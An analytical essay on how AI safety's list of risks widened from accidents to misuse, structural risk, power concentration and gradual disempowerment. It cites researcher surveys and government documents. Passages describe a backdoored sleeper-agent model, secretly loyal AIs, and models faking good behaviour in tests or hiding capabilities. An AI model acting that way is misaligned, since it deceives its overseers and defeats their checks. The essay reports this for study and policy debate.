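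One objection to this division is that real accidents usually have causes on both sides of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the problems with actual cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, which looks like a problem of exploration. But Uber had put an operator in the car because it expected an experimental car to make mistakes, and the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did, and investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". Either a better learning algorithm or closer monitoring of operators might have saved the woman.

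Raji and Dobbe also questioned the assumption that designers mean well. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and cancelled a planned second contest after a lawsuit over privacy. Raji and Dobbe doubted that the company would have cancelled it if the law hadn't protected its customers. If a company knows that a design will hurt people and uses it anyway, the harm isn't an accident under the 2016 definition, and none of the five problems covers it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the criticism to how AI developers run themselves, and recommends senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons" who look for faults.

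Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, made a more radical argument about power. He supposed that engineers had solved the technical problem of alignment, and that companies then used superintelligent machines in a market with almost no regulation. The companies that grow fastest are those that keep the most earnings after paying wages, taxes, owners and lenders, and allowing for worn-out equipment. Competition therefore favours companies that spend less on all of these, and eventually even the owners' share might fall to nothing. This can happen without anyone programming a machine with a bad goal. Pueyo assumed away nearly every political restraint, so this is an argument for having such restraints more than a forecast. It does show that machines can do what their companies want and still produce an overall result that nobody wants, a problem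 an engineer would never see by studying one cleaning robot.

### What machine learning researchers say they fear

Surveys of AI researchers began inside the early community. Müller and Bostrom told the field's most cited researchers, in a letter reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), that they would use the answers in Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*. Researchers who disliked the subject could guess from this what the survey would ask and decline.

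AI Impacts, a Californian group with links to the safety community, later ran much larger surveys and kept its invitations vague. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading venues the year before. They offered each person $50 and got 2,778 replies, from 15% of the working addresses.

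They asked 1,345 of these people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five drew the most "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Share who chose "substantial" or "extreme" |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
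| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Misuse and authoritarian control each worried nearly three-quarters of these researchers.

Each survey respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What would cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
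|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Yet the people who answered the narrower question gave higher figures. Perhaps the wording made them imagine a particular scenario. Grace and colleagues mention another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the question was asked. The 5% figure is therefore very rough. It does show that many researchers won't rule extinction out, and between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the chance at 10% or more.

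The 86% figure is a share of researchers and the 5% figure is a probability of extinction, so comparing them doesn't show that researchers worry about deepfakes instead of extinction. A researcher can think false information is nearly certain to get worse, give extinction a 5% chance, and still worry more about extinction.

The surveyed researchers had mixed views of Russell's argument. After reading a summary, 54% called the problem it describes very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on at the time. Some may never have looked into the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the AI experts in a smaller survey had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about shared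 intermediate goals.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged baseless speculation without saying how extinction would happen. The questions do leave out the mechanism. Worried people may also have been more willing to reply, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this concern fairly well. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions.

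A bigger problem is that they may not be good at forecasting. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, they gave a date of 2116, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Since a change of wording moved their forecast by nearly seventy years, their estimates of the dangers may also be far off, in either direction.

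*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers using a different method. Karanam, a member of the team, says they asked people what worried them most and sorted the written answers by hand. An open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but it finds only the worry that comes to mind first. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own, so unusual respondents could affect the result more.

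More recently, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 areas of risk most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%, so even the top concern was only about twice as common as chance would predict. The five-year limit also made experts less likely to choose dangers they expect later. Still, experts who could have chosen any of the 24 areas chose misuse and the centralization of power most often.

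### Catastrophe, or any harm?

People who disagree about what "AI safety" means cite *Concrete Problems*. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* treats AI safety as the study of long-term risks from human-level AI and calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark of that field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) think the field is much wider, and they used *Concrete Problems* as one of eleven starting points for their literature search.

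Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search ended in November 2023 and found 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, which they sorted into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data or blurred images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as AIs tampering with their own rewards or resisting correction, and included the few papers on extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues the ordinary engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer. They feared that equating AI safety with existential risk would drive away researchers who don't share that worry, and turn people who doubt predictions of existential risk against safety measures in general.

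The count is weak evidence about the field, though the fear is reasonable. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and many papers on blurred images contain "robust". They left out LessWrong and most unpublished papers, where people concerned about extinction do much of their writing. They acknowledge these limits. They found a large body of useful work on reliability, and some of its authors may never have thought of themselves as working in AI safety.

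In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) proposed that research should count as AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This would include research on bias, surveillance and private concentrations of power, as well as on terrorism and uncontrolled AI. They think most safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but don't follow it when deciding what to read, whom to fund and whom to send to speak to politicians. The separation between safety and ethics researchers supports this claim.

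Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Amodei and colleagues' phrase "unintended and harmful behavior" as a sign that something like their own definition is already common, but the phrase is narrower. If a government builds a surveillance system to crush its opponents, stopping that government is AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. Under the 2016 wording, the harm is not an accident, because the system does what it was built to do.

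Under a broad definition, fixing rude chatbots and keeping control of a superintelligence both count as safety, so a company can do only the cheaper one and still advertise its commitment to safety. The definition also doesn't help a funder decide how to divide money between the two. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits, but that still requires comparing a likely small harm with an unlikely enormous one.

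Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and 70% of all respondents said it should. For some respondents, the examples of such research also included work on bias, but this made no detectable difference to their answers.

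## What changed when policy specialists and governments joined?

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote a research agenda about accidents and left the use of AI by hackers, propagandists and secret police to others. Specialists in security, law and international relations took up those subjects over the next few years, and governments followed in 2023. They wanted a list of dangers that officials could act on, so at first they gave priority to misuse.

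### The report on malicious use

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met for a workshop at Oxford. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) set out the results a year later. It said that research on AI and society had so far dealt more with unintended harms, such as algorithmic bias, than with people who use AI to hurt others on purpose.

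Many of the authors already belonged to the safety community, although the subject was fairly new to it. Seven of the 26 worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, four at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, three at OpenAI and one at Open Philanthropy, which was also funding policy research. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had helped write *Concrete Problems*. The rest included two people from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, two from the cybersecurity company Endgame, and one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had once paid for CPSR's work on civil liberties.

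Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, and sorted the threats into three domains. The first was digital security, where they expected AI to remove the tradeoff between how many people a fraudster can reach and how well each message is tailored. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fraudster can spend a day either sending a million identical emails, which fool one recipient in 100,000, or writing 20 personal ones, which fool one in five. The first method finds ten victims and the second finds four. A program that could research its targets and write 10,000 equally effective personal emails in a day would find 2,000.

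The discussion of physical security covered terrorists who put explosives on shop-bought drones, hackers who crash self-driving cars, and swarms of thousands of tiny drones that no team of human pilots could fly. The discussion of political security covered propaganda, faked videos and surveillance. Many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens but could not afford to make much use of it. AI could pick out the likely leaders of a protest movement, or the few seconds of video worth an officer's time.

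The four recommendations were mild:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- Researchers should think about how people might misuse their work, and warn others when they foresee harm.
- The field should borrow methods from areas such as computer security, including "red teaming", in which a developer has people attack its own system to find the weak points.
- A wider range of people should join the discussion.

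They also told policymakers not to impede research unless the benefits justified it, a much softer position than Yudkowsky's early hostility to regulation.

Their questions for further research were bolder. They asked whether governments could monitor the hardware that AI needs, and whether manufacturers could build security features into AI chips. Hibbard had suggested something similar to the SL4 mailing list in 2003 and got little support. They also questioned the habit of publishing everything and asked whether companies should let customers use a model without giving them a copy. Some people still argue for openness. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers promote models that anyone can download partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence.

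Superintelligence was outside the five-year limit, but Brundage and colleagues returned to very capable AI in their conclusion. They cited the page of *Superintelligence* on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom had used to argue that a clever machine might have terrible goals. They drew a different lesson from it, that powerful AIs might have a "just add your own goals" property, so whoever stole or copied one could use it for something terrible. If people with bad intentions can control such a machine, Yudkowsky was wrong to tell Hibbard that there was nothing to fight over.

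### Accidents, misuse and structure

Brundage and colleagues had deliberately left out harms that come from competition between people who mean no harm, such as companies that race each other and neglect safety. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave these a name. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, one of the 26 authors, directed a centre for AI governance at Bostrom's institute. They observed that people in the field usually divided the risks from AI into accidents and misuse, and they added a "structural" perspective:

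| Kind of risk | Example | Who or what has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A self-driving car misreads the road and crashes | The engineer, who should be more careful or more skilled |
| Misuse | Someone turns a drone into a bomb that finds its own target | The attacker, whom the state can deter or deprive of the technology |
| Structural | AI makes nuclear powers afraid that they will lose their missiles | The incentives that everyone faces |

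The nuclear example fits neither of the first two categories. Nuclear powers deter each other because each keeps some missiles, often on submarines, that an enemy can't destroy in a surprise attack. Suppose a government in a crisis rates the harm from being struck first at 100. As long as the other side's submarines are safe, striking first would also bring harm of 100, because the other side would hit back with full force, so waiting is better unless an attack is certain.

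If AI becomes good enough at analysing sonar and satellite data to find most of the submarines, a government that strikes first faces only weak retaliation, and its expected loss falls to 30. The expected loss from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance that the other side attacks, so striking first looks better once that chance is above 30%. Each government knows that the other can make the same calculation, which makes both more nervous. The figures are invented, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible the scenario was. But if war started this way, the AI would have worked as its makers intended, without anyone necessarily using it to attack.

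They also looked again at the Uber crash in Tempe. The car had detected the woman it hit early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

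Zwetsloot and Dafoe brought back some dangers that the early community had left aside, counting monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy among the possible structural effects of AI. They presented structural risk more as a way of looking at risks than as a separate category. It works better that way, because almost any accident has some pressure behind it, as the Uber case shows, and a category that broad is hard to use.

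It also requires difficult cooperation between governments, because a country that gives up a dangerous advantage on its own may only make itself weaker. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought countries would need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, the technical means to detect violations, and the political means to punish them. Their examples of success included the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted thirty years before the United States left it.

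### Why misuse is easier to govern

Misuse involves a human adversary, and governments already have ways to deal with those. The state can threaten a hacker with prison, and it has police and spies to find him. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime with or without AI, and an international treaty has banned biological weapons since the 1970s. A minister who wants to act on AI-enabled hacking can give an existing agency more money. A misaligned model, however, can't be arrested, and no government department had any experience with one.

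Officials can also measure the danger of misuse more easily than that of misalignment. To find out whether a model could help a hacker, testers can give it a practice network and see if it breaks in. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023 in what its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls "domains critical to national security and public safety". Good behaviour in a test for misalignment proves much less, because a misaligned model might fake it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. But a model might also hide its hacking skills, and then the test for misuse would fail too.

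Misuse was also less embarrassing to talk about than loss of control. In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, used his annual account of threats to the country to mention AI systems that might evade human control. He added that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", according to the House of Lords Library. As late as February 2026, an MP asked the science department how it defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that many experts took the possibility seriously.

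An article in HSToday, an American homeland security publication, complained that control problems got less attention than "nefarious actors" and might be at least as dangerous. Some security specialists have since tried to apply methods they know to the problem. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses "indications and warning", the intelligence term for watching for signs of a coming attack. The method suits an adversary who has to prepare in the open, for example by moving troops. It will help less if a model can conceal its preparations.

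### The categories in official documents

In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic, in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the government's AI institute to this meeting. Sunak remembered them saying that the pace of progress had surprised even them. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given that October, Sunak called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He then listed the dangers, starting with chemical and biological weapons, terrorists and criminals, and ending with humanity losing control of a superintelligence, which he described as an extreme and very unlikely case.

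A week later he held a summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said this could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In a separate paragraph, they called bias, fairness and privacy critically important, but the joint agenda at the end deals with the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models.

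The Bletchley Declaration, a diplomatic text, included the early community's main worry and treated it as equal to misuse, though in very cautious language. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover.

The European Union went into more detail in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which it published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, explains that they must always assess four risks:

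- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- hacking
- harmful manipulation

A company has to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it is not, add safeguards and reassess until it is. Companies must also look for other large-scale risks, a broad category that, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), includes fundamental rights, major accidents and damage to democratic processes. A company therefore cannot ignore discrimination, but it has more freedom to decide that its model poses no serious risk of that kind. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to companies that provide the underlying models, not to AI systems. If an employer uses such a model in a hiring program that turns down women, other parts of European law have to address the discrimination.

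The chapter covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that included all the leading models in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Hibbard's threshold in 2003 was a speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. One machine running at that speed would need more than 300 years to reach the European figure, but ten thousand would need less than twelve days. Regulators like to count operations because the count is easy to check. It measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can or will do, so it works as well or as badly for misuse as for misalignment.

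Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, was one of the chairs who drafted the chapter. He also leads the International AI Safety Report, which began as one of the results of the Bletchley summit. The 2026 edition groups risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. ("Systemic risk" has a different meaning in European law, where it covers any large-scale danger from the most capable models, weapons included.)

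Companies' own safety frameworks developed alongside these documents. A British minister's account of the summit on the website of the UK Parliament records that the government encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. The text of the Code at artificialintelligenceact.eu now makes adopting such a framework the first commitment in the safety chapter. This is how the four compare:

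| | Misuse | Loss of control | Bias, privacy and similar harms | Wider effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Hacking, biotechnology, disinformation | Yes, as "issues of control" | In a separate paragraph | Not among the frontier risks |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Weapons, hacking, manipulation | Yes, always assessed | On the wider list, under fundamental rights | On the wider list |
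| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Crime, manipulation, hacking, weapons | Yes, as a malfunction | Left to other bodies | Jobs and human autonomy |
| Company frameworks | Weapons and hacking | In most | Discrimination in two of twelve | Seldom |

All four include weapons, hacking and loss of control in some form. They differ most on the harms that CPSR and the ethics researchers had studied. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias.

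### Loss of control in late 2026

In September 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, was still talking about AI mainly as a security problem. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would threaten the human species within ten years, and newspapers had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the British institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes Burnham telling the Commons that AI "poses risks to our national security" but might also help keep people safer.

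He went much further on 30 November, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports his warning that AI was approaching "recursive self-improvement" with little or no human involvement, much as Yudkowsky had planned for his "seed AI" in 1999. Burnham called it a "dangerous tipping point" and asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control. He wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to sign a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

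- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

This list begins with control and mentions bad actors at the end of the last item. Sunak's speech three years earlier had them in the opposite order.

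Burnham was relying on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's main conclusion, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The institute believed this but was "highly uncertain". Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes another line, that there are "no known methods" for ensuring a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Yudkowsky had been saying much the same since about 2003, but without the evidence from working systems that the institute had. In September, for instance, OpenAI's research agents did work that the company valued at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

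Misuse continued. Burnham told the committee that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks may have done as much as the letter to make MPs listen.

Two weeks earlier, a similar warning had appeared in Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) starts with deepfakes and algorithmic bias, then describes AI-assisted attacks on cities' water and power systems and autonomous weapons that could make a conflict escalate too fast. "More alarming still", Qing Yuan writes, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop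 unexpected goals and even threaten human survival.

One paragraph thus covers misuse, structural risk, present-day harm and misalignment. The next covers inequality between countries, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of AI venture capital. Western lists of AI's dangers seldom include this inequality, and raising it suits China's wish to speak for poorer nations.

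The essay's weight is hard to judge. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considered it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also warns that the essay may express only the journal's view, that some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. But the journal evidently stands by the passage, because Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract published on 27 November, repeats it word for word. Another sign is the safety framework China published in September. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation for international talks on AI safety, told Zhang (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), that it names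 both loss of control and malicious actors.

The American position is less settled. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham with President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. It reports that the American counterpart to Britain's institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British figure. But on 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

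### Did policymakers displace the old priorities or adopt them?

Policymakers mostly added to the safety community's list of risks. For a few years misuse took priority over misalignment in policy work, but misalignment stayed on the list. Brundage and colleagues set it aside because others already covered it. The governments at Bletchley named it alongside misuse, the EU made companies assess it, and by the end of 2026 a prime minister was putting it first.

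People carried some of the old concerns into government. Jade Leung advised on the 2018 report and on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, and both thank her. By May 2026 she was chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister. Amodei signed the 2016 technical agenda and the 2018 misuse report, met Sunak in 2023, and spoke to Burnham two days before the committee hearing. But a government with no such advisers could also have become alarmed in 2026, when companies were openly using AI systems to build their successors. The Chinese essay is some evidence for this, though its idea of an intelligence explosion could have come from the West.

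Governments did not adopt all of the early community's ideas. Bostrom had counted permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, but none of the four kinds of document in the table treats it as one. Officials worry about losing the benefits of AI, but they mean growth and better hospitals, not a posthuman future. They also do not assume that one machine will suddenly overpower everyone else. They think there is time for incident reports, inspections and a summit in November 2027, although Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the summit to act. He wants elected governments to shape AI's future, whereas Yudkowsky in 1999 had advised his supporters to evade any rules governments made.

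Governments took up less of the 2018 report's section on political security, much of which was about governments that use AI to watch and control their own people. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make states better at catching criminals, but they pointed out that this would not help prevent authoritarian abuses. Police can't be relied on to stop misuse by their own government. The Bletchley Declaration, which China and Saudi Arabia joined along with the democracies, names disinformation as the specific political danger from frontier AI.

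## How did the concentration of power become a leading concern?

By 2003 Bostrom and Hibbard had warned that the owners of the first superintelligence might use it for their own ends, but for about twenty years few people in the safety community developed the idea. Between 2023 and 2026, new papers made the concentration of power one of the field's main subjects. In the 2026 survey of 272 experts, only weapons and cyberattacks worried more respondents.

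One likely reason is that AI had begun to do what people told it. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that there was nothing to fight over, because anyone who tried to use a superintelligence for conquest would die with everybody else. By 2025 companies were selling models that followed most instructions, so it was easy to imagine a president or a chief executive using a much stronger model to seize power.

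### A coup without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out how people might use AI to seize power. Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, introduces Davidson as a researcher at the Forethought institute who studied how fast AI might take off and, more recently, coups. Davidson therefore came to the subject from work on takeoff speed, one of the early safety community's oldest questions.

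The argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A president who cancels an election needs officials to carry out the order, soldiers to clear the streets and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them may refuse. To use invented figures, if a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 95% chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs ten people, the chance rises to 60%, and if AI does all the work, there is nobody left who could refuse.

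These figures overstate the protection, because soldiers tend to join a coup once they think it is winning, and a coup can succeed even if some of them refuse. But a ruler with an army of machines doesn't have to persuade any soldiers.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways for a small group to take power, and proposed safeguards against them:

| | What might happen | Main safeguards |
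|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AIs that obey only the head of state | Rules, agreed in advance, that government AI must follow the law and not one person |
| Secret loyalty | Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve its users | Audits for hidden loyalties, and governments that buy from several independent companies |
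| Exclusive access | A few people use the strongest AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy before anyone else has it | Sharing the AI with several institutions, and outside oversight of the developer |

A secret loyalty would work like Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that a person would have planned it. The model would pass its security tests, so the army would install it in its robots, and the robots would later turn on the government. Part of this is already possible. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior.

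Today, a company's engineers might notice such a scheme and report it. Once AIs do most of the research, a secretly loyal model could build the same loyalty into its successors, and very few people would need to know.

Exclusive access matters most if AI improves so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive. Davidson and his co-authors thus kept much of the early community's forecast about speed, but dropped the assumption that nobody could control the resulting AI, which had made the owners' intentions seem unimportant.

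A government that wants to seize power won't adopt these safeguards. The best time to get them adopted is now, while most politicians and companies can't tell whether they would be among the plotters or the victims. Some of the safeguards also increase other dangers. For example, sharing the strongest models with more institutions makes a coup harder, but it also gives thieves and terrorists more places to steal them from.

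### Losing influence without a coup

People might lose power even if nobody tries to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because they do useful work themselves. If AI does that work more cheaply, most of the money they earn from it goes elsewhere.

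Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to be more responsive to their citizens. States had to build schools to get a skilled workforce, and they had reason to extend political rights to get a willing army.

A calculation with invented figures shows how citizens could lose leverage over their government. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work, a strike that halves that work costs it 40% of its revenue. If it gets 5% from people's work and the rest from taxes on AI companies, the same strike costs it 2.5%. Some oil states are already in a similar position, because they live on oil money instead of taxes and can use it to keep the army and the elite loyal while giving less attention to everyone else.

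Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. An ideology that ruins the people who believe it has usually died out with them, which limits how harmful ideologies can become. AIs that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep such an ideology alive without many human believers.

This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a government may likewise fear falling behind its rivals. Remedies in one area can also cause trouble in another. For example, a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for their living when it no longer needed them.

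In the milder version of this future, people are richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose its potential. They therefore apply Bostrom's concept to a process with no sudden leap in intelligence and no single winner. They also conclude that getting each AI to do what its designers intend would not be enough, since every system might be following the orders of a company or ministry that no longer needed people.

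The comparison with oil states is weaker evidence than it looks. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Established courts, parties and habits of voting may protect people even when the state doesn't need their taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police, ministries and courts, so its example tests only part of the theory.

Another difficulty is that people may react before they become powerless. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Millions of people who had lost their jobs could still vote, and might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this sort of objection that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and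 public opinion. Tobacco companies did this, although governments eventually restricted tobacco. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is convincing about the direction in which AI pushes institutions, but much less so about whether the damage would be permanent.

### Who is responsible?

Andrew Critch, who had once worked at MIRI, and Stuart Russell had already written about disasters with no culprit. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, observed that most research on extinction and other very large risks dealt with a single misaligned AI. Russell's own work had often described one machine and one human, which they now called "not enough". They sorted harms to society by asking who made the AI and what its makers expected:

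| Type of harm | What the makers expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable | Many companies' trading programs crash a market together |
| Bigger than expected | No major effect on society | A research prototype leaks from a laboratory |
| Worse than expected | A large effect, but a good one | A popular product solves a problem only for its own users |
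| Wilful indifference | Some harm, as a side effect of profit or influence | A company lets its product spread misinformation |
| Criminal weaponisation | Harm, on purpose | Terrorists build an AI for an attack |
| State weaponisation | Harm, on purpose, by a government | A state uses AI in a war or against its own people |

The first type resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk, which Critch and Russell cite. Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. People later undid the damage.

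Critch and Russell also invented a story about a program that predicts whether someone will be arrested. Employers use it to turn down applicants who share characteristics with past convicts. Some of those people, unable to find work, steal to get by. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the new arrest data reinforces the program's predictions. The employers, the police and the programmers each contribute to the result, but none of them planned it. Ethics researchers knew about this kind of harm long before 2023, and Critch and Russell used it to explain how all of humanity could lose power in a similar way.

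In the story of the "production web", companies first automate their managers and then nearly everyone else. Those that keep human staff can't match the others' prices and go bankrupt. Automated mining, building, transport and manufacturing companies come to supply one another and need nothing from outside. For years they also supply people with cheap goods, and most people live better. But the companies have no lasting reason to look after anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for food and can't safely shut them down.

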